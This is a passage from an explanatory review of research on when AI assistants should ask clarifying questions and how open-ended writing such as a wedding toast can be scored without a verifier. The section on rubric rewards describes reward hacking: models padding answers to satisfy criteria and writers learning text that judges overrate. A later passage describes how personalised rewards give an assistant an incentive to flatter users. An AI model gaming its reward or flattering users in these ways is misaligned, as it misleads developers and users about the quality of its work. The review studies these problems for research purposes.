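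The tie rule works as only a very small penalty for asking, so a question that helps one user in a hundred still ranks above the direct answer, however much it annoys the other ninety-nine.

The researchers used the scores to train the models with DPO. The table shows how closely the final answers matched the expected ones, out of 100:

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
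| Always asks first, imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks first, questions ranked by single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks first, questions ranked by the answers they led to | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Looking one exchange ahead clearly improved the questions, but it helped much less with deciding whether to ask. When the Llama 2 model could choose between asking and answering, it scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 for a version that chose at random but asked equally often. Its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. It was somewhat better at recognising questions it could already answer correctly (61.9% against 55.4%).

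### Simulating the rest of the conversation

One simulated exchange may be enough for a factual question, but people often write a blog post or a speech over many exchanges. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. During training, a language model plays a user with a goal, such as writing a particular article. After each reply from the assistant, the researchers simulate several ways the conversation could continue, and the reply earns the average score of those continuations:

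score = task result − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

The task result measures, for example, how closely the final document resembles the target article. The token penalty discourages long conversations, and a model judge rates engagement from 0 to 1. Simulating whole conversations takes a lot of computation, so the researchers looked only a few turns ahead and found that two turns gave a good balance between benefit and computation.

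In one of their examples, the choice of score changes which reply wins. A simulated user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives code immediately, but the code also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user did not request. The other reply first asks about the user's preferences. A model judge that scored only the reply's helpfulness rated the code higher. Scoring only the task result gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. Simulating the next two or three turns gave the question a much higher score than the code. This is a single example rated by a model, but it shows the bias that Zhang, Knox and Choi suspected.

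Wu and colleagues then had 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person exchanged at least eight messages with one of three assistants: CollabLLM, the Llama model it was built from, or that Llama model with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. Its users finished 10.4% sooner than those of the unmodified model and 15.6% sooner than those of the prompted one. More of them rated their document between 9 and 10 out of 10 (56.9%, compared with 39.3% for the unmodified model).

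The participants' comments help explain the difference. One complained that the unmodified model agreed with nearly everything, and another that the prompted model kept repeating the same questions. One CollabLLM user liked being made to think of new things, but another had to repeat information they had already given. The study compares whole assistants, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the questions.

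CollabLLM was not much better at choosing when to ask. Training on programming tasks roughly tripled how often it asked for clarification on a set of reading-comprehension questions, from 16.3% to 52.8% of the ambiguous ones and from 9.6% to 27.7% of the clear ones. The engagement score may be partly responsible, since a conversation with more questions tends to look more interactive.

### Rewarding the recovery of hidden details

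In October 2026, researchers at MIT and two other universities tested a simpler reward in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They trained an assistant to ask about images before generating them, starting from long descriptions that people had written of photographs:

1. A language model splits a description into separate details. It gives each one a weight from 0 to 1 for its importance and a yes-or-no check, such as "Is the background a blue sky?"
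2. The researchers hide between 1 and 15 details, choosing the important ones more often. A language model writes a short request from the rest.
3. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, asks a simulated user one question for every hidden detail. The simulated user has the full description but answers only what the assistant asks. If a question is too general, it tells the assistant to ask about one specific thing.
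4. The assistant writes a full description for the image generator.
5. A model judge applies the checks to see which hidden details the new description contains.

In one case, the request mentioned a yellow, diamond-shaped caution sign on a pole, with two birds nearby. It left out eight details, including the black horse and buggy pictured on the sign.

The reward is the share of the hidden details that the assistant recovers:

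u = Σ wᵢχᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Both sums run over the hidden details. The weight of detail i is wᵢ, and χᵢ is 1 if the final description passes the check and 0 otherwise.

The same method could train an assistant to write a brief for Anna's toast. Suppose the request hides five details and the assistant recovers three:

| Hidden detail | Weight | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the first marriage | 1.0 | No |
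| Dry humour | 0.9 | Yes |
| A story from childhood | 0.7 | Yes |
| Two minutes long | 0.6 | Yes |
| Sixty guests | 0.3 | No |

The weights add up to 3.5 and the recovered ones to 2.2, so the reward is 2.2 / 3.5 = 0.63. With equal weights it would be 3 / 5 = 0.6. The MIT researchers trained with equal weights because the two versions gave almost the same results on their images, but the results could differ more for a toast. An assistant that recovered everything except the first marriage would score 0.71 with these weights and 0.8 with equal ones, even though its toast might upset the whole family.

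For each request, the assistant holds 32 separate conversations, and the training algorithm compares each conversation's reward with the group's average. If the average is 0.4, a conversation with a reward of 0.6 scores 0.2 above it, and training makes everything the assistant wrote in that conversation more likely. Details that the assistant could guess from the request tend to appear in most of the 32 conversations, so they raise the average and give little advantage to any one conversation.

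On 78 new descriptions, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden details and the trained one recovered 78.2%, with the same number of questions. When they couldn't ask questions, the untrained assistant recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%. Training therefore improved the assistant's questions but left its guesses about as good as before.

Some of the improvement came from asking about broad topics. The simulated user was supposed to reveal one hidden detail at a time, but in an audit, 31% of its answers to the trained assistant revealed two or more. Of the details the assistant learned, it had asked specifically for 18% and had named the general topic for 81%. The simulated user volunteered the other 1%, so the researchers conclude that the assistant did not simply exploit the simulated user. A real person might answer a broad question less fully.

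The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who could lose patience and stop answering. They expected it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. With impatient users it recovered 65.9% of the details, slightly less than the 69.1% recovered by the version trained with patient ones.

### Seventy-six people copying photographs

The MIT study then compared the assistant trained with patient users to the untrained one in 456 rounds with 76 people. Each participant did three rounds with each assistant. In each round, the participant saw a photograph and wrote a prompt to recreate it. The assistant asked up to 15 questions, one at a time, and the participant could stop whenever they liked. The system then generated a single image.

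| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity between the description and the reference text | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in similarity between the image and the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The last two rows show how much closer the result came to the target than the participant's first prompt had, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The gains were about twice as large with the trained assistant, but small in both cases. The training clearly benefited participants who answered three to five questions, but not those who answered none or one.

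The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, and users could answer fewer of them with yes or no. Many asked what specific elements the scene should include. Rounds with the same number of answers took about as long with either assistant, so users saved time by answering fewer questions. The MIT researchers suggest that people stopped once they felt they had given enough information. Long questions may also have tired them, and the study did not measure how much effort the answers took.

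The participants' standard was fixed because the photograph stayed on the screen while they answered. They could look at it to see what they wanted, which even Anna has to remember. Unlike Ben, they did not have to form a preference. They also had a reason to care about the details, which Carla lacks, because close matches earned a bonus. A question like "What specific elements should be included?" is easy to answer with the picture in view but would be hard for Ben. It would not have helped the simulated users of DiscoverLLM, who cannot yet state some of their wishes.

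### Scoring each question separately

The MIT training gives a whole conversation one score. If four good questions and one useless one earn an above-average reward, all five become more likely. Zhang and colleagues designed DialogGRPO, the training method they published with VagueBench, to give each question its own score. They first map out many possible conversations:

1. They take a vague request whose missing information they know.
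2. A stronger model, GLM-5.1, sees the missing information and proposes several questions. A simulated user answers each one.
3. Each informative answer leads to a new state of the conversation, defined by everything the assistant now knows. Questions that reveal nothing stay in the data as poor examples.
4. When different orders of questions reveal the same information, the researchers merge the resulting states. Asking about length and then tone leads to the same place as asking about tone and then length. The result is a graph instead of an ever-branching tree.
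5. A branch ends when the assistant knows everything, when a language model judges that it knows enough to answer well, or when the conversation reaches its maximum length.

The reward for a question has two parts:

reward = average later score + α × pieces of information revealed

The researchers find the average later score by sampling several routes through the rest of the graph. A route's score is the quality of its final answer minus a penalty, λ, for each question along the way. The other part gives immediate credit for what the question revealed, up to a limit. A question that reveals nothing gets the average later score of the questions at that state, minus λ.

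In an invented example, α is 0.1, λ is 0.05, and the assistant can ask one of three questions about the toast. Asking about tone and length together reveals two things and leads to an average later score of 0.6, so the reward is 0.6 + 2α, or 0.8. Asking only about length reveals one thing and leads to a later score of 0.5, so the reward is 0.5 + α, or 0.6. Asking about the colour of the flowers reveals nothing, so the reward is the average of the other two questions' later scores, 0.55, minus λ, or 0.5.

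The training subtracts the average of the three rewards from each one and divides by their standard deviation, which gives advantages of about 1.34, −0.27 and −1.07. The model then learns to imitate each question with a weight of exp(advantage / β), where a smaller β makes the training more selective. If β is 1, the question about tone and length has about eleven times the weight of the one about flowers. The method is offline, meaning that all the questions and answers are generated beforehand. This saves a great deal of computation because no simulated user has to reply while the model is learning.

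After training, Qwen3.5-27B asked a question on 88.4% of the requests with a weakened goal and 91.2% of the vaguest ones, up from 1.6% and 2.0%. On complete requests it asked only 5.2% of the time, up from 1.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this low rate to the comparison between questions. But a simpler version that only imitated the best conversations did almost as well, with rates of 82.0%, 85.6% and 6.4% on the same three kinds of request. The model probably learned when to ask mostly from good examples of when to ask and when to answer.

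Without the later score in the reward, the final answers covered less of what the user wanted, and coverage on the vaguest requests fell from 0.67 to 0.60. Removing the immediate credit hardly changed coverage on those requests, but each question recovered slightly less information.

Coverage rose from 0.38 to 0.67 on the vaguest requests, and by 0.15, from 0.49 to 0.64, on requests with only the goal weakened. But it also rose by 0.16 on the complete requests, where nothing was missing and the model seldom asked anything. Training must therefore also have changed how the model writes its answers, and that change alone could account for the improvement on the requests with a weakened goal.

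A comparison with CollabLLM on the same Llama model supports the same conclusion. CollabLLM asked questions on 3.2% of the requests with a weakened goal and DialogGRPO on 76.6%, yet their answers had nearly the same coverage, 0.59 and 0.61. On the vaguest requests, DialogGRPO's coverage was clearly higher, at 0.49 against 0.37. The gap in ask rates may be smaller than it looks, because VagueBench's judge counts a full answer that ends with an optional question as an answer, not a question.

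### What each method assumes about the user

| Method | What the simulated user knows | What earns the reward | What a question costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-turn preferences | One expected answer | The share of users who get theirs | It loses ties |
| CollabLLM | A goal, such as the summary of an article | The task result and engagement | A penalty for length |
| Recovered details | The full description | The share of hidden details recovered | Nothing, because the number of questions is fixed |
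| DialogGRPO | The complete request | Information revealed and coverage of the final answer | A small penalty per question |
| DiscoverLLM | A tree of wishes, some of which the user cannot state yet | Wishes newly discovered | A penalty for long replies |

Most of these simulated users are patient and cooperative. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real people give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate, so their results are probably an upper limit.

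Training can allow for users who cannot answer some questions by rewarding questions they can answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) does this for software tasks. A quarter of its reward depends on whether the user could answer the questions. The other three quarters depend on whether the questions avoid repeating what the request already says, are specific to the problem, and ask for information that affects success. But a judge decides what the user can answer by reading a complete description of the problem, and no such description exists for Ben's toast because he has not yet imagined it.

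### Why stopping is harder to learn than asking

An assistant can ask excellent questions but too many of them. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tested models on ambiguous factual questions and penalized them for every turn. K2-Think V2 identified what the user meant in a high share of conversations, but it took so many turns that its total score was strongly negative. GPT-4.1, which does no extended reasoning before replying, came close to the best possible score.

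Anna's five hidden details show why choosing what to ask and deciding when to stop are different skills. Suppose each question recovers one detail and the assistant asks about the most important first. The five answers then add 0.29, 0.26, 0.20, 0.17 and 0.09 to the reward. If each question subtracts 0.1 from the reward, the assistant should stop after four, and if each subtracts 0.25, it should stop after two. The best order is the same in both cases, so an assistant can learn what to ask without knowing how much its questions bother the user, but it needs that knowledge to learn when to stop.

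If the reward does not penalize questions, an assistant that can choose when to stop asking would have no reason to stop before its limit. The MIT researchers avoided this by fixing the number of questions during training. When they later let the trained assistants decide before each question whether to stop, the assistants stopped too early, and the share of details they recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower. In the user study, participants decided when to stop, so the study did not test the assistant's own decision.

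Training can go wrong even when the penalty for asking a question is known. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) describes a game in which a shopper refers to an item, such as "that jacket", and the assistant has a list of the items it could be. The assistant can name an item or ask about a property such as price or brand. It can ask up to three questions and loses 0.1 points for each. Naming the right item earns 1 point, and naming the wrong one loses 1 point.

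With four possible items, a blind guess scores −0.5 on average. If one question rules out two of them, a guess between the other two averages 0, or −0.1 after subtracting 0.1 for the question. A second question that identifies the item brings the total to 0.8. Asking both questions therefore gains 1.3 points over a blind guess, compared with 0.4 for asking only the first.

Standard reinforcement learning often produced this mistake. The researchers first trained a model to imitate an ideal player, then continued with GRPO, a widely used method that gives each game a single score. On items that needed two questions, the model asked exactly two and named the right item 66.0% of the time, down from 85.9% before the extra training. In one of the five training runs, it almost stopped asking second questions. A single score cannot separate a useful question from a redundant one in the same game.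 Long games were also rare in training, where only 162 of 11,082 examples needed exactly three questions.

Khebour and Krishnaswamy did better by separating the decision whether to ask from the writing of questions and answers. In their system, BACE, a frozen language model writes one question and one answer at every turn, and a small trained component chooses between them. BACE asked the right number of questions and named the right item in 85.3% of the two-question cases. In cases that needed three or more questions or could not be resolved, it did so 56.2% of the time, compared with 25.0% for the model trained with GRPO and 47.9% for the imitation model.

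More than 99% of BACE's decisions followed one rule, which was to keep asking while more than one item remained possible. The rule works because the assistant has a complete list of items and one of them is correct. A wedding toast has no such list, so an assistant following this rule would keep asking and never write the toast.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, also split the problem in two, with separate rewards for what to ask and when to ask. They score what the assistant asks by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. To teach the assistant when to ask, they use human labels of which questions are ambiguous. The assistant gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for failing to ask. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear question, and gets no bonus for answering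 one directly.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on questions about financial tables asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones. When training left out the reward for knowing when to ask, those rates fell to 17.1% and 3.6%, so rewarding informative questions did not by itself teach the model to ask often enough. Even with the full method, the model asked too much. Only 16% of the questions in the dataset are ambiguous, and if the test questions had the same mix, about six in ten of the model's clarifying questions were unnecessary.

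Labels of this kind would not work well for the toast, because Anna, Ben and Carla all send the same words and their requests would get the same label. A question helps Anna but confuses Ben and delays Carla. Developers could instead record what each sender does next, such as whether people who receive a draft without being asked a question first request changes to its tone. Developers would still miss people like Anna who dislike the draft and leave without saying so.

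## How can open-ended work be scored without a verifier?

Most of the training methods in the last section score the assistant against something the researchers already have, such as a full description of a photograph or a finished article. Nobody has such a target for Ben's toast. To train an assistant to write toasts, or to find out whether asking a question led to a better toast, developers need another way to tell good toasts from poor ones. They can ask people to compare toasts, they can write down criteria, or they can watch what users do with the result.

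### How a reward model learns from pairs

A reward model gives each output a score, u, and uses the scores to predict which of two outputs a person will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

If toast A scores 2 and toast B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

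The formula allows for inconsistent choices, but it gives each toast the same score no matter who is choosing. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's choices but never reaches the model. It proves that a reward model trained on pooled choices ranks outputs by their average chance of winning a comparison, which gives the same ranking as a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes plenty of data, in which every pair is equally likely to come up, and a model flexible enough to fit any set of scores.

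### A toast that is nobody's favourite

Suppose ten people compare four toasts. As in the earlier example, six want a funny toast and four want a sentimental one. One toast is funny, one is sentimental, one is half funny and half sentimental, and one is dull. Everyone ranks the mixed toast second and the dull toast third, above the one in the tone they didn't want. The table shows how often people prefer the toast in each row to the toast in each column.

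| | Funny | Mixed | Dull | Sentimental | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funny | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 40% | – | 100% | 60% | 67% |
| Dull | 40% | 0% | – | 60% | 33% |
| Sentimental | 40% | 40% | 40% | – | 40% |

The mixed toast gets the highest score, although it is nobody's first choice and six in ten people prefer the funny one. It wins because it always beats the dull toast. Without the dull toast, the funny one would average 60% and the mixed one 50%. An assistant trained on the scores from all four toasts would learn to write the mixed one for everybody.

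The scores also don't reflect how strongly people feel. In the earlier calculation, the mixed toast was worth 7 to every user, while the funny one was worth 7.6 on average even when a mistake was serious. The reward model therefore ranks the worse choice higher. If the wrong tone did even more harm, the mixed toast could be the best single choice, but the comparisons would be the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each output. The mixed toast would get a narrow range and the funny one a wide range. The assistant could take a wide range as a sign that the best toast depends on who is asking. A question or a pair of sketches is most useful in that case. The researchers tested their method on choices that mixed two standards, helpfulness and harmlessness, so it is still unclear how well it detects differences in taste.

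### Judging taste when there are no mistakes to find

Reward models score up to 95% on RewardBench, a widely used test, but the worse response in each pair often contains an error or ignores an instruction. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) removed such clues from WritingPreferenceBench, which first appeared in 2025 and contains 1,800 pairs of texts, including speeches, eulogies and thank-you letters. Two thirds of the pairs are in English and the rest are in Chinese.

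Twenty language models wrote the texts. The researchers screened out those with serious grammatical mistakes, factual errors or clear departures from the request. Trained experts then rated the rest from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative). A pair went into the test only if at least two of three experts agreed on which text was better, the ratings differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

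Four reward models of the common kind, which output only a score, matched the experts' choice 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. That average is less certain because two of the models have almost identical English results in every genre, which looks like a copying error. Fourteen general language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%, and the best reached 68.7% in English.

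One reward model scored much higher, at 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. It writes out its reasoning before choosing, and Ying and colleagues conclude that judging taste probably requires this step. Their other results give that conclusion little support. Two similar reward models scored between 50% and 63%, and reasoning made almost no difference among the general judges. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1% in English.

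Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did not reproduce the high score either. Their paper, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, reports only 59.8% for the same model on the English pairs. Their own model, Rubric-ARM, which writes a list of criteria before judging, scored highest in their comparison at 63.2%.

Newer general models have not clearly improved on this. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges on 526 of the pairs. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7% and Kimi-K2.6 scored 55.9%, while the best result, 63.9%, came from the older and smaller Qwen3-32B. GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent verdicts on 46% of the pairs when the order of the two texts was swapped. Adding a rubric raised its score to 57.2% but helped none of the other judges. Stronger models have since replaced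 GPT-5.2 and Kimi-K2.6, and they may judge better.

Even an ideal judge would not match the labels every time, because the experts disagree. On a pair where one of the three experts dissented, an expert picked at random matches the label only two times in three. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) collects measurements of agreement on scales where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Agreement was 0.19 among three comedians who rated the originality of 240 jokes, 0.40 among seven joke writers who rated how funny 80 texts were, and 0.72 among three people who sorted videos into regular and dark humour. So a judge can probably check whether Anna's toast uses dry humour more reliably than whether it is funny.

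Model judges are also unreliable at scoring particular qualities. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between model and human scores for how surprising human-written stories were was only 0.01, and the correlations for other qualities were weak at best.

### When the more accurate judge trains the worse writer

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that choosing the most accurate judge for training can be a mistake. They first trained a large reference judge on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used its verdicts to train smaller judges, some that reasoned before choosing and some that answered at once.

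The judges that reasoned were more accurate at every size. Each judge then trained a writing model, which repeatedly wrote two stories and learned to make the one the judge chose more likely. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced the better writer, according to the reference judge.

In the main comparison, the writer trained by the reasoning judge reached an Elo rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the other writer reached 961. A higher rating means more wins. The likely explanation is that during training the writer begins to produce stories unlike those on which the researchers had measured the judge's accuracy. It can then learn to write stories that the judge overrates.

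The reference judge, like the judges that came out ahead, answers immediately, so it may share their preferences. A smaller check with a different judge was inconclusive. The experiment still shows that a high score on a test like WritingPreferenceBench does not guarantee that a judge will train a good writer.

Selecting from finished drafts is a less risky use of a judge. In *StoryAlign* (2026), a small model wrote 16 stories for each prompt, and reward models trained on people's story preferences picked ones that scored higher on a separate evaluation. The small model did not learn from these choices, so it could not adapt to the reward models' weaknesses. An assistant could likewise draft 16 toasts and show the user only the one a judge picks.

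### From criteria to rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an answer key is a rubric whose only criterion is whether the answer is correct. Open-ended work needs more criteria, and somebody has to write them. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, but expert rubrics are too expensive for the many thousands of requests used in training.

Xu and colleagues therefore have a model write them. Their method works as follows:

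1. The rubric writer reads the request and lists hard rules, such as a length the user asked for, and general principles, such as a clear structure.
2. A judge compares a new response with a reference response from the same assistant. It checks the most important hard rule first and then the other criteria, and picks a winner.
3. The judge compares the two again in the opposite order. The new response earns 1 for winning both times, 0.5 for winning once and 0 for losing both times.
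4. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Before this, the rubric writer and the judge train in turns on pairs of responses where the preferred one is already known. Both receive a reward when the judge, using the rubric, picks the preferred response.

The researchers used this method and a simpler one, based on DPO, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Repeated rounds of DPO raised its score on the creative tasks in WildBench, a collection of real user requests, from 50.1 to 57.3. An earlier checklist-based method reached 51.9. On a separate creative writing test, the new method scored 39.3 and an earlier rubric method scored 38.8. Models score both tests, so the gains may partly reflect those models' scoring biases.

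When part of the work can be checked, a verifier can score that part and a rubric can score the rest. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a project that used verifiers for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open questions, and got better results than with either alone.

A rubric can also penalize things a response should avoid. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted score like the one in the first section, but a response also earns the weight of each bad feature it avoids. Suppose Anna's rubric keeps the earlier weights (2 for the couple's names, 1 for length and 1 for a joke) and adds 4 for not mentioning the first marriage. A toast that mentions the marriage but meets every other criterion scores 4/8, or 0.5, while one that lacks only the joke scores 7/8,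 or 0.88.

Xu and colleagues' rubric writer could not have included the criterion about the marriage, because it is given only the request and its instructions rule out anything specific to the topic. It would write the same kind of rubric for Anna, Ben and Carla, with criteria such as engaging language and a clear structure. The last section's reward for recovered details avoids this problem only because the researchers hid the details themselves.

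### How a model can pass the rubric and get worse

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces much of it to rewards that reduce a complex goal to a single number, and lists rubrics as one remedy. But models can hack rubrics too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the example of a model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary, which satisfies the criterion "well-organized" whatever the content.

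Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI distinguished two causes by training small models on medical and science questions. One cause is a judge that applies the criteria badly. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the model's reward kept rising while its answers improved much less. Early in the medical training, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just begun to mark as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

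Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a claim without stating it, or matched only the general topic. For example, a judge might mark the toast as meeting the criterion "tells a childhood story and connects it to the marriage" when it only tells the story.

The other cause is the rubric itself. The three stronger judges compared the original model's answers with those of the medical model trained with the better judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 after training, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

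About 90% of the weight in the rubrics the researchers examined went to including something, and only 9% to penalizing errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. The researchers did not test whether changing this balance would solve the problem. They did not study creative writing either, but a toast could easily have the same problem. A rubric might give points for a childhood story, a joke, a welcome to the groom and thanks to both sets of parents, and an assistant could include all of these and still write a speech that bores the guests.

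*Rubric Dropout* proposes leaving out a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so that a fixed template scores well less reliably. This could discourage the bulleted summary, but it can't add criteria missing from the rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to see when a model begins to exploit them. Developers of writing assistants could borrow a simpler check from the medical study and have some judges compare the work without seeing the rubric.

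### Supplying the missing purpose and audience

Judges also have to guess what the request leaves out. One who likes sentimental speeches may give Anna's dry toast a lower score than one who likes dry humour. Malaviya and colleagues reduce this guesswork by inventing the missing details. A language model writes up to ten follow-up questions for each request, with several possible answers to each, and another model picks a consistent set of answers. For the toast, the answers might be that the guests are close family and that the speaker wants dry humour.

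The researchers compared three pairs of models on 100 requests per pair, with three people judging each pair of responses. In one condition neither the models nor the judges had the context, in another only the judges had it, and in the third both had it. The table gives the percentage of wins for the first and second model in each pair. The rest were ties.

| Models | No context | Judges only | Models and judges |
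|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40–49 | 41–51 | 53–33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 59–38 | 46–36 | 56–24 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 39–54 | 37–50 | 49–34 |

The ranking changed in two of the three pairs when both the models and the judges had the context, but in none when only the human judges had it. The reversals therefore seem to come mainly from some models using context better than others, although with so few requests, some of the smaller leads could be due to chance.

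Malaviya and colleagues also found that people agreed with one another 3 to 9 percentage points more often when everyone had the context, though only the largest increase was statistically significant. Judges were also less likely to cite style or other surface features to explain their choices. This second effect probably matters more for creative work, because context lets a judge consider whether a toast suits a particular family. But the context is invented, and this kind of evaluation can't show whether the assistant would have guessed what a real user wanted.

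*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) applied a similar idea to reward models. Language models wrote four responses to the same request in very different styles, then rewrote the request four times so that each version suited only one response. For the toast, one version might come from a best man who wants something short and casual, and another from a father who wants a long, formal speech.

The best of 24 reward models picked the right response about 49% of the time, and 45% of the time for writing, compared with 25% by chance. Reward models that output only a score did better here than those that generate text. Ying and colleagues found the reverse, so neither design is clearly better for judging taste. The request made the desired style clear here, so reward models have trouble with more than unstated preferences.

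### Rewards for one user

Developers can also give the reward model information about the user. It could then score the funny toast highly for one person and poorly for another, instead of averaging their preferences. The main difficulty is that most people provide very few comparisons, so the model has to start from what other users like and adjust.

Suppose 60% of users like funny speeches and the rest like sentimental ones. Given two drafts, users who like funny speeches choose the funnier one 80% of the time, and the others choose it 30% of the time. If a new user chooses the funnier draft once, the probability that they like funny speeches rises from 0.6 to 0.8:

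0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.8

A second choice of the same kind raises it to 0.91. Two choices can therefore be very informative if they concerned a similar speech for a similar audience. If they concerned jokes for an office party, the reward model could make the same mistake as an assistant that relies on a misleading memory.

A user's past choices also depend on what the assistant showed them. If Ben has only seen warm toasts, he will seem from his record to like warmth. Rewarding the assistant for pleasing one person also gives it a reason to flatter them. It might tell a father that his speech is perfect because he enjoys hearing that, even if the speech is ten minutes too long.

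### What users do with the toast

When an assistant has many users, their actions provide far more evidence about the quality of its work than any group of paid judges could. Users copy a toast it wrote, change it, ask for another or leave, and they do so with their own purposes in mind. But each of these actions can have causes other than the quality of the toast.

| Signal | What it may mean | What else can cause it |
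|---|---|---|
| Accepting the text unchanged | The toast is good | The user is in a hurry, doesn't care or hasn't checked it |
| Making few edits | Little was wrong | The user gave up on the draft and wrote their own |
| Making many edits | The draft was poor | The user liked it enough to add their own stories |
| Sending many messages | The user enjoys working on the toast | The assistant keeps getting it wrong |
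| Returning another day | The last toast went well | Habit, a subscription, or a toast that still needs fixing |
| Votes from other readers | The writing is good | Popularity and the time of posting, as Ying and colleagues note about Reddit |

User acceptance is a less reliable score when the assistant asks questions, because users who had answered them were more willing to accept faulty replies. A developer who rewards acceptance could unintentionally train the assistant to ask questions that make people less careful.

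A developer can learn more from what users change than from how many edits they make. If Anna deletes a sentence about her sister's first marriage, she reveals a standard she never stated. If she fills in a blank with the groom's name, the draft worked as intended. A model could sort edits into corrections, personal details and changes of taste, though it would sometimes have to guess. The developer can't tell from edits whether Anna would have preferred a completely different toast.

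Developers can rule out some of the other causes by randomly assigning each user one of two versions of the assistant. Hurried and careful users should then be equally common in both groups, so a difference in edits must come from the assistant. Even so, if one version writes longer toasts and users edit them less, the toasts may be better, or users may have stopped reading before the end.

The assistant could get the most direct evidence by asking after the wedding how the toast went. Few people would reply, and those whose toast went very well or very badly would probably be the most likely to. The reaction also depends on the speaker's nerves and the guests' generosity, not just the writing. But the person answering would at least have heard how the family reacted, which is information that no reward model or paid judge has.

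## How can the choice between asking, offering and committing be evaluated?

A test of this choice has to measure how much of the user's time and effort the response took, as well as how good the result was. An assistant that produced a good toast could have asked Anna eight questions first, or made Carla read three openings she didn't want. The test also has to separate results for different kinds of user.

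### Why one score is not enough

The toast calculation shows that an average can hide differences between people. The table uses the earlier values for a serious mistake, so Anna and Ben lose 6 points if the tone is wrong, while Carla loses none.

| | Anna | Ben | Carla | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to a funny toast | 7.6 | 7.6 | 10 | 8.4 |
| Ask about the tone | 9.5 | 7.1 | 9.5 | 8.7 |
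| Show two sketches | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Anna does better with a question and Carla with a finished toast, but a developer who looked only at the last column would train the assistant to show everyone sketches. An assistant that could tell the three users apart would average about 9.6.

Scores that record only success or failure leave out even more. In τ-bench, a widely used test, an AI agent handles customers' requests to an airline or a shop, and a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. A language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people play the customers instead and asked them to rate the conversations. The customers judged 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their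 ratings of efficiency and of how human the agent seemed were nearly the same for passed and failed conversations. The program's result is clearly a poor measure of how the conversation went for the customers, though some of the mismatch may be their own error, since they couldn't see the database.

### Six things to measure

| Measure | How to take it |
|---|---|
| Fit of the final result | The user rates the finished work, or a judge compares it with the user's full brief |
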